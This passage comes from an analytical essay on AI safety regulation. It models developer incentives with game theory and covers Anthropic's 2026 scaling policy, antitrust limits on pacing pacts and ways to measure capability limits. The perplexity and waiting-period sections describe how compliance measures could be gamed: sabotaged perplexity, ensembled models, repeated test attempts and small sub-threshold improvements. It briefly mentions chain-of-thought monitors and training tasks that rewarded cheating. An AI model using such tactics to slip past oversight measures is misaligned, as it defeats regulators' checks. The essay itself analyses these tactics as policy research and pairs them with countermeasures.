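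The game assumes that the specialist knows exactly how safe the developer's model is. But *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that no single company in a real supply chain has a complete picture of the system, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that companies building on a model depend on the developer for information about the model's limitations. Suppose the floor is 0.6 and the specialist thinks the developer contributed 0.25 when it actually contributed 0.05. The specialist adds 0.35, and the product ends up at 0.4, below both the floor and the unregulated level. So even a floor above current practice can reduce safety if the specialist can't see how much the developer contributed and nobody tests the finished product.

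The proofs also assume one developer and one specialist. Laufer and colleagues give an example with three specialists in which a common floor makes all three products less safe, but they leave competition for later work. Competing developers might have to keep their models safe to avoid losing specialists to a rival. However, a developer might also earn more by leaving specialists more training to do, because according to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026), it also supplies the computing they use to adapt its model.

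### The evidence from existing rules

The European Union's AI Act doesn't place every duty on the specialist. It has separate obligations for companies that provide general-purpose models, build systems with them or put those systems to use. It also treats a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system as that system's provider, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). This is closer to a floor on both the developer and the specialist than to a floor on one of them, but it keeps lenient limits from reducing safety only if the developer's duties are demanding enough.

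Liability can create a similar problem. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a principle from the economics of accidents: if several parties can each reduce a harm, any party that doesn't have to pay for it will invest too little in preventing it. It also argues that no jurisdiction has yet deliberately decided who should be liable for failures at each stage of an AI system.

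*Regulating AI Agents* cites research suggesting that software providers have sometimes shifted risk management onto their users. This fits the model, but it doesn't show that a lenient rule caused the shift or that the shift made the products less safe.

A lenient limit could also affect later laws, but a game played only once leaves out this effect. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that weak rules might make stronger ones easier to pass or convince people that the problem is already solved. It finds the evidence for both effects unclear.

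### How strict and lenient limits can both fail

The finding that lenient limits can backfire is compatible with the flat-penalty result, in which strict limits fail because companies break them. Laufer and colleagues assume that companies always comply or leave the market, while the flat-penalty argument is about whether companies comply.

The example can include both problems. Suppose the specialist can break the limit and pay an expected penalty of 0.01, about 5% of its unregulated profit. It would add 0.25 without any rule, and this penalty makes it willing to add up to 0.35 to comply. The developer then either contributes enough to make compliance worthwhile for the specialist or ignores the limit.

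| Floor on the specialist alone | Certain enforcement: developer's part | Certain enforcement: finished product | Penalty of 0.01: developer's part | Penalty of 0.01: finished product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The floor of 0.4 makes the product less safe in both cases, because even a small penalty makes the specialist obey such an easy rule. The floor of 1 makes the product safer only when enforcement is certain. With the small penalty, the specialist breaks the limit, and the product is as safe as it would have been with no limit.

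With a penalty of 0.01, floors above 0.5 and up to about 0.82 improve the product. Quadrupling the penalty raises the upper end to about 1.02. The lower end stays at 0.5 whatever the penalty, because it depends on what the two companies would have done without a rule.

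## How unrestricted rivals change the incentive

The two companies in the fine-tuning game supply one product together. Leading AI developers more often sell similar products to the same customers, so the cost of a limit to one developer depends on which others have to meet it. A security firm can't get exploits written by switching developers if every model on the market refuses to write them. But if one rival's model will write them, the developers whose models refuse may lose the firm's business, including its ordinary coding work.

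### A game between two developers

Suppose two developers each choose whether to adopt a limit without knowing the other's choice. The table gives one developer's profit in arbitrary units, and the rival faces the same figures.

| | Rival adopts the limit | Rival stays unrestricted |
|---|---|---|
| Developer adopts the limit | 8 | 3 |
| Developer stays unrestricted | 9 | 6 |

Each developer would earn more if both adopted the limit (8) than if neither did (6), for instance because a serious incident could bring lawsuits and public anger on the whole industry. But a developer earns more by staying unrestricted, whatever its rival does. It earns 9 instead of 8 if the rival adopts the limit, and 6 instead of 3 if the rival doesn't. So neither adopts the limit, and each earns 6. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

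A limit costs a developer 1 if its rival is also bound by it and 3 if the rival isn't. A regulator that estimates the cost of compliance from one company's accounts could therefore be wrong by a factor of three.

An expected penalty of 2 for staying unrestricted lowers an unrestricted developer's payoff to 7 if its rival adopts the limit and to 4 if the rival doesn't. Adopting the limit would earn the developer 8 and 3 in those two cases, so it does better by matching its rival's choice. The outcomes in which both adopt the limit and in which neither does are therefore both stable, meaning that neither developer can gain by changing its choice alone.

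Which outcome occurs depends on how much each developer trusts the other to adopt the limit. If a developer thinks its rival will adopt with probability p, it expects to earn 3 + 5p by adopting and 4 + 3p by staying unrestricted, so adopting is better if p is above one-half. With a penalty of 4 for staying unrestricted, adopting is better whatever the rival does, so both developers adopt and neither pays the penalty.

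| Expected penalty | Unrestricted, rival limited | Unrestricted, rival unrestricted | Confidence in the rival needed to adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 6 | No level is enough |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | Above 50% |
| 2.5 | 6.5 | 3.5 | Above 25% |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | None |

Trust is harder to establish among several competitors. Suppose a developer has four rivals, and a single unrestricted one would take its customers. With a penalty of 2, the developer has an incentive to adopt the limit only if it sees a more than 50% chance that all four rivals will adopt it too. If the rivals choose independently, it has to be about 84% confident that each one will.

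The penalty may also not apply to a rival in another country. That rival will stay unrestricted because it earns more that way whatever the other developer does. The developer subject to the law then earns 3 if it complies and 6 minus the penalty if it doesn't, so it complies only if the penalty is at least 3. If both developers face the penalty and trust each other to comply, any penalty above 1 is enough.

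### What makes cooperation easier

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) wrote while at OpenAI, treats careful development as a problem of this kind. It lists five conditions that help companies cooperate, each matching part of the game. High trust means a high p. The other four are a large shared gain from cooperating (the 8), a small loss from cooperating alone (the 3), a small gain from exploiting a cautious rival (the 9) and a large shared loss if nobody cooperates (the 6).

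A small change in one of these values can matter a good deal. With a penalty of 2, if the profit of a developer that limits itself alone rises from 3 to 3.5, the developer needs to be only 33% confident that others will follow, rather than 50%. A short delay or a narrow restriction could have this effect, because the developer loses less if nobody follows.

The profits in the game are also based on the assumption that being first is valuable. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that this may be wrong, since companies that enter a market later can learn from the leader's research and often do better. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gives another reason to doubt the value of staying unrestricted. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, he argues that developers already have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour because consumers won't buy a dangerous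 product.

Customers might plausibly reward the safer developer when the risk is an agent that deletes its owner's files. This is much less plausible when the risk is a model that helps a stranger attack somebody else, since the buyer bears none of the harm. Customers also have trouble judging how safe a complex model is, as Askell and colleagues point out, so they may not reward the safer developer even when they want to.

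Repeated competition can make cooperation possible without any penalty. Suppose each developer keeps to the limit until the other breaks it, then ignores the limit in every later round. The first developer to break it gains 1 in that round and loses 2 in each later one, so it does better by complying if it values the next round at more than a third of the present one. This works only if the rival can see the breach and there are later rounds. A developer that expects its next model to settle the race for good has little reason to worry about retaliation.

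### Anthropic's policy of February 2026

For more than two years, Anthropic's policy appeared to bind it whatever its rivals did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, instead makes delay depend on what competitors are doing. Its commitments on competitors mostly concern "highly capable" models, currently defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.

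| What Anthropic believes about its competitors | What it commits to do |
|---|---|
| None will soon have a highly capable model | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All that have such a model, or soon will, can show that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed their safety, and delay until it can |
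| One has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table has no row for a competitor with a highly capable model and weak safeguards, and Anthropic makes no promise to delay in that case. This closely resembles how a developer behaves in the game with a penalty of 2, where it limits itself if its rival does but not otherwise. Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever others do.

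The company's main argument is that one developer's pause could make the world less safe. If careful developers stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a company executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

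Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. Its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous, particularly in biology, where its models passed most of the quick tests but the company still couldn't show that the risk was high. The US government had moved slowly on safety. Some safeguards that future models would need looked impossible for one company to provide. The research organisation RAND describes its highest standard for protecting model weights, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

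Only some of these reasons concern rivals. Even a company with no competitors could not meet a security standard that is not yet achievable. Anthropic says it introduced its current safeguards alone and at reasonable cost, which suggests that competition becomes a serious obstacle only for much stricter limits.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, think the old promise was weaker than it looked. They explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a footnote already let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. The first version of the policy reserved that exception for an extreme emergency, and the second broadened it. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals didn't match them. Under the 2026 version, it starts from weaker safeguards and will raise them if rivals do or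 if it has a clear lead.

They still see a loss, because breaking a promise to pause would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators, and pausing would have been a credible warning to everyone else. A report that admits to unacceptable risk while justifying a release won't get the same reaction. They add that many readers had taken the pledge as binding and that Anthropic didn't correct them, so some people now trust its other commitments less. In the game, a modest penalty needs that kind of trust to work.

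Williams and Freund nevertheless came to view the change more favourably. The old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. The new policy requires regular risk reports, which also cover some models used only inside the company. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals would create the danger anyway, its board and the trust that oversees the company must approve the report. But Williams and Freund note that Anthropic mostly sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

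They also worry that other companies will cite the change as a reason to weaken their own policies. Eleven companies have adopted similar frameworks since 2023, and the requirements in OpenAI's already depend partly on what rivals do. When several companies make their restraint conditional on each other's, a single defection, or a mistaken belief that one has occurred, can release them all. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which of its scenarios applies.

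Independent evaluators working inside each company could supply some of that information and so, in effect, raise p. Amodei proposed them in September 2026, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reports that Altman backed the idea.

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still included the appendix on competitors. Amodei estimates that US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests that Anthropic will seldom be sure of a significant lead. Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks in November anyway, so the policy sets a minimum and doesn't fully predict what the company will do.

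### Whether customers would switch

The gap between 8 and 3 in the game depends on customers leaving a limited developer for an unrestricted one. They are unlikely to leave over a narrow biology limit that almost none of them notice. A limit on cyber ability affects more paying customers, and a general delay affects nearly all of them.

Of the alternatives to a restricted model, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the hardest to limit. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September 2026 estimate by Mozilla that these models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. Many open-weight models come from China and cost less to run. People also share "abliterated" versions online, which have had their refusal training removed.

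If the estimate is right, a six-week delay uses up about a third of a closed model's lead over open ones, and a 90-day delay nearly three-quarters. If a restriction lasted much longer than four months, customers and attackers would both have access to an open model of similar general ability, though the gap in a particular dangerous skill could be wider or narrower. WPXI reports a longer estimate from Amodei, who says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Both estimates come from interested parties, since Mozilla promotes open software and Anthropic sells closed models.

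Customers won't necessarily switch to a rival model because it is nearly as capable. Vercel's August figures give mixed evidence, with open models leading in traffic and Anthropic in spending. Many users had evidently chosen a cheaper model for at least some tasks, but the customers who paid most were still paying for Claude.

Google's release of Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026 gave customers another model to switch to. But one platform's spending shares on the day of a release are weak evidence that customers switched. Suppose customers spend $1 million a day on a platform, including $600,000 on one developer's models. If other users spend an extra $100,000 trying a new rival model, the first developer's share falls from 60% to about 55%, even though its revenue hasn't changed. A platform's figures also leave out spending by companies that buy directly from the developer.

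Following the same customers for several months would give better evidence. If limits drive people away, customers whose requests are often blocked should leave sooner than similar customers who are rarely refused.

### Lobbying for limits that cover everyone

A developer that fears unrestricted rivals has a reason to want the government to restrict them. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were warning US policymakers about powerful Chinese open-weight models, according to an Axios report cited by Tom's Hardware. A single federal review covering every model on the American market would reduce the two companies' risk of losing customers to a rival that skipped the safeguards. It would do less to stop attackers, who could still download the weights abroad.

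Both companies have also supported federal rules for American developers. In June, Amodei proposed mandatory testing that would extend to loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios. OpenAI said in September that it supported a federal framework proposed by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. It was also open to a Senate plan. According to Asianet Newsable, that plan would require developers of advanced models to adopt safeguards, and the government would help test them.

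Amodei's November essay went further and called for the government to block the training or release of models that reach certain capabilities without matching safety improvements. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports his view that only a law can secure widespread compliance. In the game, this corresponds to raising the penalty from 2 to 4.

### The charge of regulatory capture

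Companies can also ask for regulation because it hurts their competitors. Regulatory capture occurs when rules come to serve the companies they govern at the expense of the public. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's proposals to a drug approval process designed by brand-name drug makers and so expensive that generic drugs never reach the market.

The economic argument is sound but limited. Suppose a mandatory review costs each developer $50 million. That is about 0.07% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million a year. A uniform rule therefore burdens the smaller company much more. If the rule drives that company out of the market, the survivor might earn more than the 9 it could have made as the only unrestricted developer.

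Open-weight developers can't rely on blocking dangerous uses, because users can disable the safeguards. A rule that demands reliable safeguards against misuse may therefore amount to a ban on releasing the weights of a capable model. The alternative is to remove the dangerous capability from the model itself, which is much harder for cyber skills than for virology.

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which helps enforce US antitrust law, said that companies asking for regulations together with an antitrust exemption set off "all of my alarm bells". The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also quotes Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, who objects to a small group of commercially aligned companies writing the rules. Cohere competes with those companies, so Gomez has a commercial interest too.

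The timing of the companies' calls for a slowdown has also attracted suspicion. Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that the calls came just as Chinese models were undercutting American ones on price. She believes the companies have real safety concerns as well as commercial ones. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, also thinks many of the safety views are sincere, but warns against letting the companies form a "safety cartel".

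Amodei rejects the idea that the only options are rules that concentrate power or no rules. In a post on X, he called equating regulation with regulatory capture an oversimplification common in Silicon Valley, and pointed out that many people elsewhere see regulation as a constraint on corporate power. In its policy, Anthropic recommends that any industry-wide rules try to avoid burdening smaller developers unnecessarily. The company has also accepted embedded evaluators and a training delay without waiting for a law to impose them on other developers.

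Those actions count against the view that safety is only a pretext, but they don't show whether a particular rule would shut out competitors. A developer caught in the prisoner's dilemma and a developer hoping to exclude start-ups would both ask for a limit that binds everyone, but they should differ over whether to exempt small companies whose models are far below the dangerous level. The developer caught in the dilemma would accept the exemption because those companies pose little threat to its sales of advanced models, while the one hoping to exclude start-ups would resist it.

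### Why rivals cannot simply agree

Even if both developers earn more when both adopt the limit, a contract to adopt it could be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact to slow development can look like competitors agreeing to produce less.

Some agreements, such as price fixing, are illegal *per se*, so a court doesn't consider their effects. Courts judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that the choice of test would probably decide a case about a pacing agreement. If a court saw the agreement as a bare restriction on output, a safety argument would be unlikely to save it.

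Even the rule of reason leaves limited room for safety arguments, because it weighs effects on competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, makes an argument that fits the test better. He contends that preventing a catastrophe increases output, and that the law protects agreements to prevent one as ancillary restraints, which are restrictions that support a legitimate joint project.

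The risk therefore depends on the form of the agreement. According to Holland & Knight, a promise to slow down together is much riskier than a joint investment in safety research that lets each company set its own timetable. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic that the developers' own statements had put them in a difficult position. They could have proposed shared safety protocols and treated slower releases as a consequence. A shared ceiling on capability, like the one OpenAI's chief scientist proposed, would be hard to describe that way.

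Agreements about safety can also break the law. The European Commission fined carmakers the equivalent of about $1 billion after they worked together on emissions technology and then agreed not to do better than the legal minimum. AI developers could face a similar charge if they settled on a common standard and agreed not to exceed it. Restricting access to a model also carries some legal risk. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* cites an April analysis arguing that Project Glasswing might violate the Sherman Act because its members share technical information and get a model that others can't buy.

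Several forms of protection exist or are under discussion, but none clearly covers an agreement to slow down.

| Protection | What it covers | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Joint research and production ventures | Offers only partial protection for pacing agreements |
| Justice Department business review | A specific plan that companies submit in advance | Private parties might still sue |
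| Joint policy statement on cybersecurity, 2014 | Sharing technical information about threats | Says nothing definite about pace, output or release dates |
| Proposal by Senators Banks and Schiff, 2026 | Sharing information on loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data | Doesn't extend to a joint slowdown |

In December 2024, the federal agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had described "safety zones" that would not normally attract enforcement. They asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 and had not issued one by July, according to AI Central.

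Officials and companies disagree about whether developers need a new exemption from antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks existing law can accommodate cooperation on safety and has offered to meet any leading developer with a concrete concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. OpenAI told reporters that its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind didn't require a waiver.

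But those talks seem to concern safety practices, while Amodei wants companies to be able to coordinate on the pace of development. He has suggested limits on training compute, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI, and he acknowledges that some of this would need government mediation or an antitrust waiver. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Lawmakers and smaller companies have resisted the request, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

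A statute that limits every developer largely avoids the antitrust problem, because each company is obeying the law and needs no agreement with its competitors. A company can also publish its own policy that responds to what rivals do, as Anthropic has. That is legally safer than a pact, but it depends on the other companies choosing to respond in kind.

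## How the wording and measurement of a limit affect compliance

Any limit, whether set by a statute, a pact between rivals or a company's own policy, needs a way to determine when a developer has crossed it. The choice of measure affects the burden of compliance, because a crude measure makes developers give up harmless abilities along with the dangerous one. It also affects how developers respond, since changing a measured number is often easier than reducing the danger it is meant to indicate.

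### What a limit can measure

The simplest measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can calculate it before training begins. For example, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations.

That model would fall just below a threshold that Anthropic proposed in June 2026. According to BestHub, the proposal would require outside testing of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations if the developer also has AI revenue above $500 million or spends more than $1 billion on AI research.

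Training compute is only a rough indicator of how dangerous a model is. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that some very large models pose little risk and some small ones pose a lot. More efficient training methods also weaken the link over time. If they halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, a run of 10²⁵ operations two years from now would produce a model as capable as one that takes 4 × 10²⁵ today. The paper therefore recommends compute as a first filter for finding models that need a closer look. If the filter flags a harmless model, the model goes through a round of tests, but the developer doesn't lose the product.

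A test of the dangerous ability itself is a closer measure, and a developer that removes the ability gets credit for doing so. But *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) points out that any test uses a limited number of questions, so a model that fails on one sample may pass on another. Suppose a model must give harmful answers to fewer than 10% of 200 questions to pass, and its true rate is 12%. It will still pass about one time in six. If the developer can take four different versions of the test and submit the best result, the chance of passing rises to about one-half.

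A limit could instead count real harm, such as successful attacks that used the model. This would not restrict harmless abilities, and a developer could improve the figure mainly by preventing attacks or disputing that its model was involved. But the evidence arrives only after the damage, and catastrophes are too rare to measure this way. Amodei's November proposals give outcomes a smaller role. Companies would have to publish serious incidents that their models caused, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

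OpenAI has suggested a fourth measure, general skill at predicting text.

| Measure | How closely it tracks danger | Harmless ability lost | Cheap ways round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Loosely, and less closely as methods improve | A lot, if the limit is a ban rather than a filter | More efficient training, or a run just below the threshold |
| Score on a dangerous-ability test | Closely, if testers try hard to draw the ability out | Little for virology, more for cyber | Training towards the test, or repeated attempts |
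| Real-world harm | Most closely, but after the event | Least | Disputing the model's role |
| General predictive skill | Only through general ability | A lot | Gains from later training, or deliberately worse predictions |

### OpenAI's perplexity ceiling

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published its chief scientist's proposal for a shared development ceiling, together with figures that leading developers usually keep secret. The measure is perplexity. For a text of N tokens,

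perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and Σ adds up the logarithms for all N tokens. Log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, is the logarithm of this number, so it is simply the average of −ln pᵢ.

Suppose a model gives the first token of a two-token text a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8. The log-perplexity is (0.69 + 2.08)/2, or about 1.39, and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0.

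OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives log-perplexities for the company's base models, which have finished pretraining but not the later stages. OpenAI measured them on internal code that it had kept out of training. The probabilities in the table are calculated from the published values, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Ability that OpenAI associates with this level |
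|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

Lower log-perplexity is better, so a limit on ability would set a minimum log-perplexity. Developers would commit not to go below an agreed value until they reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors. These monitors look for signs of trouble in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Pachocki expects current methods of checking models to work less well as log-perplexity falls.

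Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that he did not say what the first limit should be or when it should take effect. He expects new abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but he did not propose that range as the limit, and the milestone is only an example. Until developers agree on the limit and when it takes effect, nobody can estimate what it would cost or say whether a company has complied.

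Pachocki argues for perplexity because other measures quickly go out of date. The tests that researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely useless by the time of GPT-4, because newer models answered nearly everything correctly. Perplexity still distinguishes between models, and developers can measure it even when they don't know which new abilities to test for. In a comment that thezvi reproduces, a METR researcher who posts as Tenobrus wrote that perplexity was a better basis for limits than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seemed to come from greater efficiency. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around".

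The link between perplexity and danger is still indirect. OpenAI acknowledges that perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which perplexity values. thezvi adds that perplexity and mathematical skill may have improved together simply because the models were improving in every way.

Removing a dangerous ability would also not help a developer comply. If it left all virology out of its training data, its model would predict OpenAI's code about as well as before and would be just as close to the ceiling. Its customers would still lose every harmless improvement that a better base model would have brought. That is a lot to give up to prevent a known danger that developers can remove separately. It is easier to justify for dangers that nobody has identified yet, which are the ones Pachocki is worried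 about.

### Comparing one developer with another

A shared limit needs measurements that are comparable across companies. Developers split text into tokens in different ways, and Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Each token is then easier to predict, which makes Anthropic's log-perplexity look lower.

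Two models can predict a 1,000-byte passage equally well, with −ln pᵢ adding up to 200 for both, and still have different log-perplexities because they split the passage into different numbers of tokens. A model that splits it into 250 tokens has a log-perplexity of 0.80, while one that splits it into 320 tokens has a log-perplexity of about 0.63. If the minimum allowed were 0.70, only the second model's developer would be in breach. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens gives 0.2 for both models.

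OpenAI employees replied that the adjustment was easy and that the company had not made a specific proposal. Part of Davidmanheim's complaint is that a company seeking a common rule in good faith shouldn't leave its rivals to explain why the rule must change to be fair to them.

Microsoft has shown that a direct comparison is possible. Mustafa Suleyman reported that its MAI-2 Base model had a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's test data, with the text split in the same way. He called this a special case and suggested comparing other developers' models in bits per byte, a version of the correction above. Anthropic had not published comparable figures. According to thezvi, securities law might be the reason, because the company was in a quiet period until 14 December following its listing.

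The choice of test data matters too. A company that trains heavily on code will do well on a test made of code, even if its models haven't improved much at anything else. According to thezvi, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is partly an artefact of measurement. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, however, Ivanov measured open-weight models on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all newer than the models' training data, and the three sets of results agreed closely. But developers under a binding limit would have a reason to make the results diverge that the developers of those models lacked.

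Nobody knows the lowest error a model could reach, because some of what people write is unpredictable. Suppose the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.60. A fall from 0.99 to 0.93 would remove 15% of the avoidable error, while an equal fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38%. OpenAI expects small gains near the floor to bring large jumps in ability, so a seemingly small mistake in setting the limit could have a large effect.

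### What the ceiling would miss

The later stages of training can teach a model to reason at length, use tools and complete long tasks without lowering the base model's perplexity. thezvi notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's log-perplexity would have permitted nearly all the progress between the two models.

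Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue if a cap held the perplexity of base models fixed. For 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, he used the base model's perplexity and the release date to predict the score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Among models with the same perplexity, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the progress would have continued under the cap (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%).

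At that rate, an improvement that now takes a year would take nearly two. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading closed models or would hold under a cap. Developers that could no longer improve pretraining would presumably move money and staff to later training, which might reduce the slowdown. But later training might run out of capabilities to draw from a base model that never improves.

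A developer could also raise its model's measured perplexity on purpose. Ivanov's footnote describes an extreme case, a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite because it gives zero probability to a letter that occurs there, yet it could be extremely capable. A subtler method would be to take 10% of the probability from every prediction and spread it thinly over nonsense. This would add 0.105 to the log-perplexity, moving a model from 0.68 to about 0.79, and would almost never change its first choice of token. Evaluators with access to the model could detect and reverse this particular trick, but they would have to look for it.

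Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks perplexity is very easy to game in this way. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage is trivial, but thinks most other plausible measures are easier to manipulate.

If a ceiling applies to each base model separately, a developer can lawfully get round it by combining models. Suppose one model gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3 to two successive tokens, and another gives 0.3 and 0.8. Each has a log-perplexity of 0.71. Averaging their predictions gives 0.55 for both tokens, which lowers the log-perplexity to 0.60. Real models agree much more than these two, so the gain would be smaller, and running both costs more than running one. A rule-maker could prevent this workaround by testing the complete system that the developer uses.

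### Amodei's thresholds and waiting period

Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out five principles for legislation, including one limit based on capability and another based on time. Under the capability limit, a qualified agency would set the thresholds at which the government could block a model whose safeguards had not kept pace. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei prefers this to caps on computing power, but gives no values for the thresholds.

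An agency can drop a test that has become too easy, or add one for a danger that nobody foresaw, without waiting for a new statute. It can also allow a dangerous ability if safeguards have improved enough to match it, which gives developers a reason to invest in them. Under the perplexity ceiling, a company with better filters still could not cross the limit before the agreed milestone. The disadvantage of Amodei's approach is that a developer may commit billions of dollars to a training run without knowing how the agency will judge the result.

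He wants any decision to block a model to follow a well-defined administrative process, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) supports giving the government the power to block models but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgements, because the science of assessing these risks is too immature. He would rather cap the computing that companies use for AI research, which is easier to measure but also slows harmless research. Stein-Perlman favours such a cap because a limit that applies only to finished models lets a company keep discovering better methods and then advance very quickly once the limit ends.

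Amodei's waiting period applies to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. For 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a new frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve future ones, and the agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company exempts work on security, alignment and safety once it has cleared a model for internal use. Researchers can use the wait to study the new model before it helps build its successor.

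The developer's main loss from the wait is slower research, because the wait doesn't by itself take any product off sale. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimated the slowdown with their own model of AI progress.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
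| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians with wide uncertainty. The estimates for the longer wait assume that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every improvement, however small. By the same model's estimate, Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. A one-off delay leaves the rest of the company's research running, whereas a wait recurs with each new AI model.

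The phrase "significantly greater" gives companies an obvious way to avoid the rule. Suppose the agency defines it as a gain of at least 5 points on some index. A company could then make six improvements of 4 points each, gaining 24 points in total without ever having to wait. The agency could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed a wait. The second improvement would then require a wait, because the combined gain would be 8 points.

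The exemption for safety work is harder to define. If a company uses its new model to repair training tasks that rewarded cheating, the next model will be both better behaved and more useful. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety and which as capability. Embedded evaluators, another of Amodei's five principles, could check those decisions, but they would need an agreed definition.

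### When a test can exclude violators

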